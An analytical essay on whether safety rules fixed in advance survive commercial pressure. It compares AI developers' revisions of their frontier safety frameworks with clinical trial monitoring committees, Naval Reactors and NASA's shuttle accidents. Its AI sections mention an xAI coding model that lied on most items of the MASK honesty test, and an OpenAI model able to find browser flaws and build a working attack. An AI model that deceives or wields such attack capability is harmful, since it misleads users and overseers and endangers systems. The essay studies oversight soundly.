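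Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest account of its constraints is better than a promise it would not keep. They also point out that using the old version's escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little to the risk from rivals, even if this was untrue. These arguments are persuasive about the pause but less so about smaller requirements, such as the written case for models that can replace a junior researcher, which Anthropic could have kept without stopping work.

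### OpenAI's blank space at the top

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "living document", and it substantially changed the framework in April 2025. Before then, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". The new version removed the "low" and "medium" levels. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

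OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards for models at the Critical level. It said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but did not promise to. However, the text beside each Critical threshold required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and let other work continue. On August 28, it restarted the large training run it had held back. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical, still without having revised its 2025 framework.

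The threshold worked well. OpenAI had defined it more than a year earlier, and when Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack, the company applied the definition to its own model even though this had some drawbacks for the company. OpenAI can argue that it also obeyed the instruction to halt, because it set new safeguard requirements before restarting the large run. But it wrote those requirements when it already had Astra and was considering a release, which is why Not For Private Gain calls them improvised. They may still be good safeguards, but there was no earlier standard to check them against.

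### Precise numbers with loose edges

Other disputes have been about which models a rule covers, which can be unclear even when the threshold is precise. Gallagher, who writes for a publication critical of the companies, describes xAI's August 2025 rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

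In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Critics said that High capability required safeguards in case the model itself misbehaved. OpenAI replied that the requirement was ambiguously worded and was meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure.

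The framework partly supports OpenAI's reading, because one requirement for a report on such safeguards appears in a row about long-range autonomy. But that requirement applies to a model with High capability in any tracked area, and the separate guidelines for cybersecurity require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The critics' reading is therefore more natural. In any case, OpenAI decided what its rule meant when it had a finished model to release, and setting rules in advance is supposed to prevent such decisions at that stage.

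### Telling learning from rationalisation

Companies need to revise their tests and thresholds because the first versions were guesses about technology that did not exist yet. Keeping a useless test also wastes effort that could go into a better one. Karnofsky complains that people treat every loosening of the rules as dishonourable, which makes it harder to admit mistakes.

The timing of a rule change is one clue to whether it was a rationalisation. Karnofsky had pushed for version 3.0 for about a year, so it was not an excuse devised just before a launch. But Anthropic's leaders already expected the old thresholds to constrain the company soon, and the change relieved them of that burden. OpenAI's interpretation of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex looks worse on timing because a particular release depended on it.

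The direction of change over many revisions is more informative than any single revision. If honest learning were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, the chance that at least nine out of ten revisions would loosen it would be about 1 percent. A lopsided record would not prove bias, because the early rules may have been too strict. In that case, the company should be able to say which findings showed that they were and when it learned of them.

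Anthropic publishes a dated changelog going back to the first version of its policy. This helps, but readers can still miss what has been removed. In 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude 4 Opus without meeting an early commitment about its next level of safeguards, ASL-4. Anthropic had changed that commitment, but its version history page did not highlight the change. Readers could find it in a marked-up document linked from the page.

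A more useful record would list, for each change, who proposed it, which models the company was testing at the time, and their results so far. The company could also apply both the old and new rules to its next few models and publish both outcomes. Everyone could then see whether the new rule had allowed a release that the old one would have stopped, and watch what happened after that release.

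## Do independent committees in clinical trials correct sponsors' optimism?

Someone still has to apply a rule fixed in advance, and in the hypothetical release that would be a team with a launch date to meet. Many large clinical trials give that job to a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board. While the committee follows the results, the sponsor (the company or agency that pays for the trial) agrees not to look at them.

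### How a committee works

Suppose a company tests a heart drug on 10,000 people. Half take the drug and half take a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. Before the first patient enrols, the company recruits a committee of perhaps five people, including doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. The committee and the company agree on what sort of result would justify stopping early. Every few months, the same steps follow:

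1. A statistician who has no part in running the trial sorts the results by treatment and sends them to the committee.
2. The committee meets the sponsor and the investigators, the doctors and scientists running the trial, in an open session. They discuss how the trial is going, but not which group is doing better.
3. The sponsor and the investigators leave. In a closed session, the members compare deaths, illnesses and side effects in the two groups and vote.
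4. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. If the advice is to continue, the sponsor doesn't see the figures.

*Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) gives an example of why the secrecy matters. A team is testing whether a drug relieves heart failure when another trial reports that a similar drug helps people live longer. The team wants to make survival its main outcome. If a statistician involved in that choice already knows that survival looks good, the team is choosing its outcome after seeing the results, which trial registration exists to prevent. Most industry trials therefore use two statisticians, one for the team and one for the committee. The drawback is that the committee's statistician may know the study less well.

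Early randomised trials had no independent committees. The investigators or the funder usually monitored the results themselves, many people knew the results, and trials often stopped as soon as a difference looked statistically significant. In 1967 a group chaired by the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg advised the US National Heart Institute on how to run large trials. Its report, known as the Greenberg report, was the first in the United States to recommend independent committees, according to DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999).

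### How big a difference should stop a trial?

Checking one outcome repeatedly has the same drawback as measuring many outcomes, because each check is another chance for a lucky result. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5 percent level, a drug that does nothing has about a 14 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A stopping boundary brings that chance back to 5 percent by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks.

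The evidence can be measured by counting deaths. If the two groups are the same size and the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. The gap between the groups then has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the total number of deaths, so the size of the gap in standard errors is:

***z* = (deaths in one group − deaths in the other) / √(all deaths)**

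A widely used boundary, named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, requires *z* to reach 2.04 × √(5/*k*) at look number *k* of five. For a trial that plans to run until 250 people have died, that means:

| Deaths so far | *z* needed | Smallest split that would stop the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.56 | 42 to 8 |
| 100 | 3.23 | 67 to 33 |
| 150 | 2.63 | 92 to 58 |
| 200 | 2.28 | 117 to 83 |
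| 250 | 2.04 | 142 to 108 |

The gap needed is 34 deaths every time. That is overwhelming when 50 people have died and merely convincing when 250 have.

A committee can also treat underestimating risk as worse than overestimating it, by requiring less evidence to declare harm than to declare benefit. In MERIT-HF, a trial of the drug metoprolol for heart failure, the boundary for declaring a survival benefit before the planned end was 3.5 standard errors, while the boundary for harm started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3. Doctors had reason for caution because they had previously avoided such drugs in heart failure for fear of doing damage.

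Committees treat stopping boundaries as guidelines because a drug that reduces deaths may turn out to be dangerous in some other way. But Ellenberg thinks that members who ignore a boundary merely because the effect looks too good to be true should have asked for a stricter one at the start.

### CAST and the one-sided design

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with many extra beats were about four times as likely to die, so it seemed obvious that suppressing the beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested this with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

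The investigators expected 30 percent fewer sudden deaths. They tested only for benefit, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, so a result 1.64 standard errors in the drugs' favour would have counted as success. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the investigators reasoned that demonstrating harm was not the trial's main purpose, and that a committee would be unlikely to let a trial run until it had shown harm.

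The committee met in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled, and voted to tighten the test's significance level to 2.5 percent. This raised the threshold for success to 1.96 standard errors, the same as in an ordinary two-sided trial. It also cut the trial's power, its chance of detecting the expected benefit, from 90 percent to about 85. The members then added a matching boundary for harm, which they called advisory because they did not want it to bind them.

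The committee members did not expect to need the harm boundary, and they seem to have shared much of the general optimism about the drugs. They still corrected its effect on the design by insisting on an ordinary standard of proof, which they could do because they joined before there were any results to defend.

In September 1988 the committee saw its first figures, with the treatments labelled only X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y, a gap of 3.4 standard errors. Someone who believed in the drugs could have assumed that X was the drug group and that the drugs were highly effective. The members chose not to find out which group was which because they had seen only about 5 percent of the deaths they expected. They agreed to meet again in six months.

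Y was the active treatment, and the result was already past the advisory boundary for harm. The figures were incomplete, though. Once the clinics had reported all their deaths up to that point, the count was 22 to 10, which was worrying but inside the boundary. If the committee had stopped the trial in September, the evidence for stopping would have weakened as the remaining reports came in.

The centre that handled the data did its own monthly monitoring, and in late January 1989 it told the institute that the gap had widened. The institute saw the results by treatment on February 13. The committee learned of them on a conference call on March 2 and asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and search for unreported deaths. By the time it met in April, there had been 33 sudden deaths and 56 deaths from all causes among patients on encainide or flecainide, compared with 9 and 22 among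 those on placebo. The committee recommended stopping both drugs. Pratt and Moye report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that deaths from arrhythmia had risen 3.6-fold instead of falling as expected.

The data centre's staff raised the alarm, and the sponsor knew before the committee did, so the trial might well have stopped without a committee. The committee did add a stopping boundary that everyone had accepted before the bad news, and a group of outsiders willing to say that a popular treatment was killing people.

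Moricizine stayed in the trial because few patients had taken it and its results leaned slightly in its favour. Everyone had originally received an active drug during the first two weeks, but in the redesigned trial patients took either moricizine or a placebo during that period. By July 1991, 15 people had died suddenly on moricizine in those two weeks and 3 on placebo, and the committee recommended stopping the moricizine trial too.

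A committee can only judge the outcomes that a trial measures. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) follows the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how the heart-rhythm drugs reached the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) organised a conference with the manufacturers on what evidence the drugs should need. A cardiologist with company support led the conference and headed off criticism. The FDA then accepted a reduction in extra heartbeats as sufficient evidence, although some of its staff knew that this did not guarantee a benefit to patients. Even a perfectly independent committee watching those earlier trials would have seen the drugs reduce extra heartbeats, as their makers said they did.

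### Pfizer's week with torcetrapib

By late 2006 Pfizer had invested nearly $1 billion in torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol. The drug's main trial, ILLUMINATE, had enrolled about 15,000 people. Half took torcetrapib with Lipitor, Pfizer's best-selling cholesterol drug, and half took Lipitor alone.

On Thursday, November 30, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, spoke to investors. *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down* (Honey, 2007) quotes him calling torcetrapib "one of the most important compounds of our generation". On Friday evening the trial's committee telephoned Pfizer to recommend stopping the trial. Eighty-two people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 people not taking it. Senior executives were discussing the figures by 8 a.m. on Saturday and decided within three hours to stop the trial, according to *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*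 (Berenson, 2006). Pfizer then lost $21 billion in market value, according to The New York Sun's *Pfizer Shares Fall 11% on Failure Of Cholesterol Drug*.

The groups were almost the same size, so the gap in deaths was:

*z* = (82 − 51) / √(82 + 51) = 31 / √133 ≈ 2.7

If torcetrapib had no effect on deaths, a single look at the data would show a gap that large in either direction about 0.7 percent of the time. The committee looked every month, which made a false alarm more likely. But heart failure and other problems were also more common on torcetrapib, and the members had concluded that the results could not reverse in its favour. Under MERIT-HF's boundaries, a z-score of 2.7 would have been enough to stop a trial for harm but well short of the threshold for benefit.

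Nobody at Pfizer had seen the figures on deaths by Thursday, so Kindler was not explaining them away. A month earlier, the independent committee had told the company that there was no reason to stop the trial, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). Pfizer (2006) said that the head of the steering committee, the academics in charge of the study, was also "very surprised". Their optimism came from the drug's effect on cholesterol and from earlier studies. Because the independent committee kept the monthly figures from them, they could not dismiss a small excess of deaths as noise and get used to it, and by the time they saw the figures there was little to dispute.

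Pfizer might also have stopped the trial if it had been monitoring the data itself. Its quick decision to stop counts in its favour, although continuing after outsiders had told it to stop would have been hard to explain to patients and the FDA.

### What Orexigen did with the early results

The LIGHT trial better shows what can happen when a sponsor does see the figures. Orexigen wanted to sell Contrave, a weight-loss drug that slightly raises blood pressure and heart rate. Before approving it, the FDA wanted evidence that the drug did not double the risk of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. The agency agreed to accept an interim result from LIGHT, after a quarter of the planned 378 events, and the committee gave that result to a small team at Orexigen in November 2013. The result was otherwise supposed to stay confidential, because the trial had to continue and rule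 out a smaller increase of 40 percent.

The first interim results strongly favored Contrave, with 35 events on the drug and 59 on placebo. Orexigen shared them with more than 100 people inside and outside the company, according to NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015). The results became public in March 2015, in a patent that claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk.

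By the halfway look, which the committee had just completed, the totals were 90 on the drug and 102 on placebo. Subtracting the first look gives the events in between:

| | Contrave | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| First look | 35 | 59 |
| Between the looks | 55 | 43 |
| Halfway total | 90 | 102 |
| Final total | 119 | 124 |

The apparent reduction in risk shrank from 41 percent to 12 percent, and then to 5 percent by the time the trial closed. The first result was about 2.5 standard errors from zero. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) used a 99.7 percent confidence interval at the halfway point, which requires a result about 3 standard errors from zero. By that standard, the result Orexigen patented could have been luck. The later reversal could be luck too, since 55 to 43 is only 1.2 standard errors from an even split.

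Steven Nissen, who led the trial, and others had pleaded with Orexigen not to publish. After it did, the trial's academic leaders recommended ending the trial, because doctors and patients who had heard of a 41 percent reduction would be reluctant to accept a placebo. The companies announced that the trial was ending but left out the halfway figures, so the academics released them. Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty argued in an editorial, described in TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* (2016), that publishing the halfway figures might have been enough to save the trial.

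The LIGHT trial supports keeping sponsors blind to early results, but it shows how only one company behaved. Nissen pointed out that the makers of two diabetes drugs had received early results under similar rules without any such breakdown. The weak point was approving drugs on early results from such trials, an idea originally proposed by Nissen and Thomas Fleming, the chair of LIGHT's own committee, rather than by Orexigen. Sharfstein suggested that the investigators send those results straight to the FDA, so that the company would never hold them.

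### The chair of the Vioxx committee

The VIGOR trial compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older painkiller. Merck later withdrew Vioxx after evidence emerged that it could cause heart attacks and strokes. Outsiders who examined the trials discovered that the chair of VIGOR's committee had what Ellenberg calls "nontrivial financial relationships" with Merck. Many people concluded, "fairly or unfairly", that the chair had been less strict about the safety data than someone without those ties would have been.

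Ellenberg says that nobody can prove this either way, which is true of a single decision, since the chair may have voted exactly as a disinterested expert would. But when a committee recommends continuing a trial, it publishes no figures, so outsiders can rely only on the members' independence and competence. This secrecy protected ILLUMINATE, but it also makes a conflict of interest on the committee more damaging.

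A committee also has little influence over what the sponsor publishes. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) mentions VIGOR, a trial whose published results left out some heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx.

### How optimistic are investigators?

Investigators have to write down in the trial plan how large an effect they expect, and comparing that number with the result is a fair test of whether they were too optimistic. CAST's investigators greatly overestimated the effect, and DeMets and colleagues describe other trials in which investigators were much more confident than the evidence justified.

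| Trial | Reason for confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAST, encainide and flecainide | Investigators planned for 30 percent fewer sudden deaths | 33 sudden deaths on the drugs, 9 on placebo |
| VEST, vesnarinone for heart failure | 13 deaths on the drug and 33 on placebo in a smaller trial | 292 deaths on the higher dose, 242 on placebo |
| CARET, beta-carotene against lung cancer | People who consumed more beta-carotene seemed to have less cancer | 28 percent higher risk of lung cancer |

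These are extreme cases, chosen because the treatments did harm, so they cannot show how optimistic investigators usually are. Kaplan and Irvin's survey of large heart trials is better evidence of that. Only 2 of the 25 later trials in the survey succeeded. A trial with 85 percent power, which CAST had after the committee's change, has an 85 percent chance of succeeding if the treatment works as well as its planners assumed. If all 25 trials had that power and all the assumptions were right, about 21 should have succeeded.

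Some of that gap probably isn't bias. Planners may enter the smallest benefit that would matter to patients, or one large enough to keep the trial affordable, rather than the benefit they expect. But 2 successes instead of 21 is hard to explain unless many planners expected too much.

These results came from running the trials until they gave a reliable answer, with or without a committee. A committee mainly limits how long patients bear the consequences of planners' mistaken optimism and stops people with a stake in the trial from changing it as disappointing results come in, but it doesn't make planners less optimistic.

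A committee that assumed the worst would also do harm. Early in ISIS-1, a trial of atenolol after heart attacks, deaths were higher among patients given the drug, by about two standard errors. The committee let the trial continue, and among 16,000 patients atenolol eventually reduced deaths by 15 percent. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy, women taking hormones had 1.8 times the risk of heart disease after one year, but by four years the risks were almost equal. DeMets and colleagues say that early signs of harm often fade like this but rarely reverse completely as they did in ISIS-1. Insiders who say that an early warning is probably noise are sometimes right, and the ISIS-1 committee, which had no commercial interest in atenolol, reached the same view.

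### When stopping early exaggerates a benefit

Committees can even add to optimism when they stop a trial because the treatment seems to be working. Suppose a committee stops a trial once the gap in deaths between the two groups reaches three standard errors. After 100 deaths, the gap must be at least 30, or 65 deaths in the control group and 35 in the treatment group, so any trial stopped then will report at least 46 percent fewer deaths. If the drug really prevents 20 percent of deaths, the reported effect will be more than twice the true one. After 400 deaths, the smallest gap that would stop the trial is 230 to 170, a reduction of 26 percent, and the exaggeration is much smaller.

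Ellenberg describes a dispute over work by Bassler and colleagues on stopping trials early for benefit. Their 2010 comparison found that trials that stopped early for benefit reported larger effects than trials of the same treatments that did not. Bassler's side concludes that committees should avoid stopping early for benefit. Their critics reply that the difference is expected from the arithmetic, that the overall bias is small, and that statisticians can correct for it. They also doubt that it is ethical to keep giving people a placebo to measure a life-saving effect more precisely.

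The critics have a good case when the benefit is survival and the boundary is strict. There is more reason to wait when the benefit is smaller or the drug's side effects take years to appear. A trial can cross even a strict boundary for benefit early, as MERIT-HF did halfway through.

### The limits of a committee's independence

Sponsors usually choose and pay the committee members, as Pfizer did for the ILLUMINATE trial. DeMets and colleagues recommend that members receive ordinary consulting fees and hold no investments in the sponsor. But the people who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it, so banning all such connections would exclude much of the expertise.

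Most committees also only advise, and many sponsors see more of the accumulating data than Pfizer did. Lundh and colleagues examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. In 40 of them, the sponsor had access to accumulating data, in two cases through a seat on the committee. In 24 of those 40, the sponsor could stop the trial for a broad range of reasons or without constraint. Some of these sponsors may have seen only totals for both groups combined, which would reveal less.

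Public funders have interfered as well. During the Women's Health Initiative, a large set of trials, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute refused to let the committee meet without its staff and sometimes pressed members to change their recommendations. A 2009 paper described the institute working with committees to revise advice it did not like. Members who depended on government research grants had an obvious reason to comply. The institute has since allowed committees to meet alone.

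Members also worry about lawsuits, and some companies promise to cover their legal costs. Ellenberg points out that the company's lawyers might then be defending a committee member even though their main duty is to the company.

US law does little to fix any of this. FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent (Hall Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024). In February 2024 the FDA published draft guidance to replace its 2006 advice. Under the draft, the sponsor would still convene the committee, which would still make recommendations (King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, 2024). The draft is neither final nor in effect (Advarra, *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*). The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder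 of medical research, is consulting on an update to its own monitoring policy.

No experiment has compared similar trials with and without committees, and it would be difficult to persuade patients to join the trials without them. The remaining evidence is case histories, which over-represent dramatic rescues. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman collected nine trials in which a treatment did harm, and eight of them ended earlier than planned. This is consistent with committees working, but sponsors watching the same figures might have stopped some of the eight themselves. A cheaper experiment could at least test whether company scientists and outsiders judge the same data differently. Researchers could take interim figures from old trials, remove the drug names, and ask both groups whether to stop. They could tell half of the company scientists that the drug belongs to their own employer.

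## Can a technical authority inside an organisation stay sceptical?

A trial's monitoring committee meets every few months and sees only what others send it. That would not work for an organisation that designs reactors or spacecraft, where engineers settle safety questions every day. Some of these organisations instead have a technical authority, an internal unit whose consent managers need on technical safety and which does not answer to those managers. Its members have access and knowledge that outsiders often lack. But they work alongside the people who want to go ahead, often for decades, and may come to share their view.

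The US Navy's reactor programme is the best-known technical authority that seems to have stayed sceptical. After NASA lost a second space shuttle, investigators cited the programme as a model for the agency.

### How Naval Reactors works

Naval Reactors, officially the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, has run the reactors on American warships since the first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. A single director is responsible for all of them, from design to disposal. The director holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and can go directly to the head of either.

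President Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12344 requires the director of the naval nuclear propulsion program to have a technical background in the field and sets an eight-year term (Reagan Library, 1982). The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy can end the term early only if both agree, so a director who angers the Navy by holding up a submarine has some protection. The order stays in force until Congress changes it, so a president cannot withdraw it alone (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

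NASA staff studied the programme in 2002 and 2003 as part of the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, and NASA (2003) describes how a proposal gets approved. Suppose engineers at one of the programme's two laboratories want to change a valve. They must write their recommendation without first asking headquarters whether it will agree. If a colleague objects, they include the objection and explain why they rejected it. At headquarters, the engineer responsible for the valve drafts a reply and sends copies to every affected section, plus a pink copy to the director. Reviewers must be satisfied that the change works in their own speciality and makes sense overall. Anyone who still disagrees writes a dissent, which goes to the director with the proposal.

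The ban on sounding out headquarters guards against the conformity that Tetlock and colleagues found in their experiments, where people shifted towards an audience's views when they knew what those views were.

Headquarters also keeps 6 to 20 of its staff at each shipyard and about 70 at each laboratory. The shipyard staff make unannounced checks on any shift and can stop an unsafe operation. The head of each field office talks privately with the director at least every two weeks. The heads come from headquarters and often return there to senior jobs, so their careers don't depend on pleasing the shipyard. Every manager has technical training, including the director of public communications. The main contractors earn a fixed fee with no bonuses, which removes one reason to rush.

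The safety section at Naval Reactors has no veto. Its head manages no equipment and so has less reason to trade safety for lower cost, but is only one of 25 section heads. Naval Reactors wants every engineer to feel responsible for safety, and fears that a powerful safety office would make other engineers less careful. Safety disputes go to the director, as other disputes do. The director therefore has to stay sceptical while also being responsible for delivering working reactors.

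A Naval Reactors official helped to write and check this description, so it may be closer to how the programme is meant to work than to how it works day to day. But in the early 1990s the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, spent 14 months examining the programme with full access and found no significant deficiencies. Its staff read more than 1,700 incident reports. Most were about minor faults such as blown fuses and loose wires, and people who report those will probably report more serious problems too.

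Naval Reactors' reputation can also spare it scrutiny. When the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, reviewed its own management after the second shuttle accident, it left out the programme because of its "recognized strong safety program".

### The record and the loss of the Thresher

By December 2024 the programme's reactors had run for a combined total of more than 7,600 years, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). The programme has never reported a reactor accident.

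The Navy's record of 7,600 reactor-years without a meltdown is good, but an organisation no safer than the civilian average could have matched it with some luck. Civilian power reactors have had five severe meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At that rate, 7,600 reactor-years would produce 1.9 meltdowns on average, and none about 15 percent of the time (*e*^−1.9). The Soviet navy is a closer comparison because it also ran submarine reactors. Several of them had fatal accidents, including those on K-19 in 1961 and K-431 in 1985.

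The record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. USS Thresher, a nuclear-powered submarine, sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst, and that seawater had damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Without the reactor, the submarine could not drive itself upwards, and its ballast tanks did not empty fast enough. Naval Reactors does not count the sinking as a reactor accident because the reactor itself shut down safely. It later introduced a faster way to restart a reactor at sea, which suggests the old procedure had protected the reactor better than the crew.

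Two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and make sure submarines can surface. Sullivan (2003), the admiral who then held authority over its technical requirements, described it to Congress. Managers who build or overhaul submarines cannot relax a requirement without the technical authority's approval, and a separate office checks that they comply.

Unlike Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE can be judged by comparing losses before and after it began. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The drop is large, though SUBSAFE cannot account for all of it, because submarines also improved in other ways over those decades.

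### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of January 27, 1986, NASA managers spoke by phone with Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. The launch of Challenger the next morning would be the coldest yet. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. They recommended against launching with the joints below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

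NASA's managers disputed the evidence, pointing out that gas had also got past the seals on a warm day. One said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the contractor had something close to a veto. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing the seven people aboard.

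Thiokol's people later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, that they normally had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening they felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail.

They couldn't prove it, partly because their charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals. The commission added the flights without damage. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. Seven of those flights had damaged seals, including all four of the coldest. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven is:

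(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.4 percent

Under the usual burden of proof, the engineers would not have needed this calculation. Nobody had evidence that the seals worked in such cold, and that would have been enough to delay the launch.

### What the Columbia investigators recommended

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia 81.9 seconds after launch. Mission managers decided it was not a safety problem, although some engineers were worried. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and another seven people died.

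The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found the same pattern before the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The shuttle's original design allowed neither foam strikes nor damaged seals. When the shuttle survived the first cases, engineers concluded that it could tolerate them, and each safe landing then seemed to confirm this. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". Vaughan had already written a book about Challenger and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the accidents, so the similar accounts of the two accidents are not independent.

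NASA set up a headquarters safety office after the Challenger accident, but when Columbia was lost, the Shuttle programme still paid for most of the safety staff who checked its work. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the programme, the centre and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of their own activities. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of its report, that this "did not reflect reality".

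Waivers were another weakness. The programme listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. NASA's benchmarking team traced this to NASA's philosophy of setting ambitious requirements and expecting to waive some, whereas the Navy set requirements that its engineers could meet and then enforced them. AI developers have similarly made safety commitments that they later found too demanding to keep.

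The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. It alone could grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick quotes a board member, Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

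The board cited Naval Reactors as a model because it separates technical authority from programme management. But the benchmarking team thought Naval Reactors was organised more like the Shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE, since its project officers and technical heads all report to one director. Both descriptions are accurate, but Naval Reactors and the Shuttle programme settled disputes differently. At Naval Reactors, the lead technical section resolves a technical question, and the director steps in if others still disagree. In the Shuttle programme, the programme manager decided, and the engineering and safety directors could only appeal. The board proposed an authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule, which is closer to SUBSAFE.

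The board also cited figures from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. Rockets launched under this system failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Verification may not have caused the difference, because commercial companies may have been flying newer or riskier rockets. The figures also come from a briefing at the corporation's own forum.

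The benchmarking team warned that each person with an independent veto weakens the project manager's authority, and therefore the manager's accountability for the result. Ultimate responsibility for safety then moves up to whoever can settle disagreements between them.

### What NASA built afterwards

NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to run its own tests and analyses for any programme. By 2005 NASA had given authority over technical requirements to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. NASA soon replaced this arrangement with the system it still uses, in which engineering, safety and medical authorities get their money from outside the programmes they check. These authorities must agree before a programme accepts a serious safety risk, and a disagreement can go up to NASA's administrator.

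In 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia, the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching because foam could still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Both accepted the decision, and the flight went well. The new authorities did not stop the launch, but Griffin had to hear their objection and take personal responsibility for rejecting it. In 1986, by contrast, the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

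The shuttle's 22 flights without a loss after Columbia are weak evidence that NASA's reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68 percent chance of flying 22 more safely.

### Starliner as a later test

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time, taking two to the space station. Its thrusters malfunctioned on the way. According to NASA, the mission was planned to last 8 to 14 days, but the agency extended it to 93 while engineers ran tests, then brought the capsule back empty. The astronauts came home in March 2025 on a capsule built by Boeing's rival SpaceX.

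Boeing had argued that Starliner could bring the crew home, and the empty capsule did land safely. NASA's decision to return it empty was still reasonable because engineers did not fully understand the thruster problem, and this time the agency treated that uncertainty as a reason not to fly the crew.

In February 2026 NASA released an independent team's findings and classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, the same category as Challenger and Columbia, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). The administrator, Jared Isaacman, said "the most troubling failure revealed by this investigation" was in decision making and leadership, not hardware, according to The Space Review. He also criticised what NASA had permitted in pursuit of its "overarching programmatic objectives of having two providers", as quoted in Chemical Facility Security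 News' *NASA Releases Starliner CFT Investigation Report* (2026).

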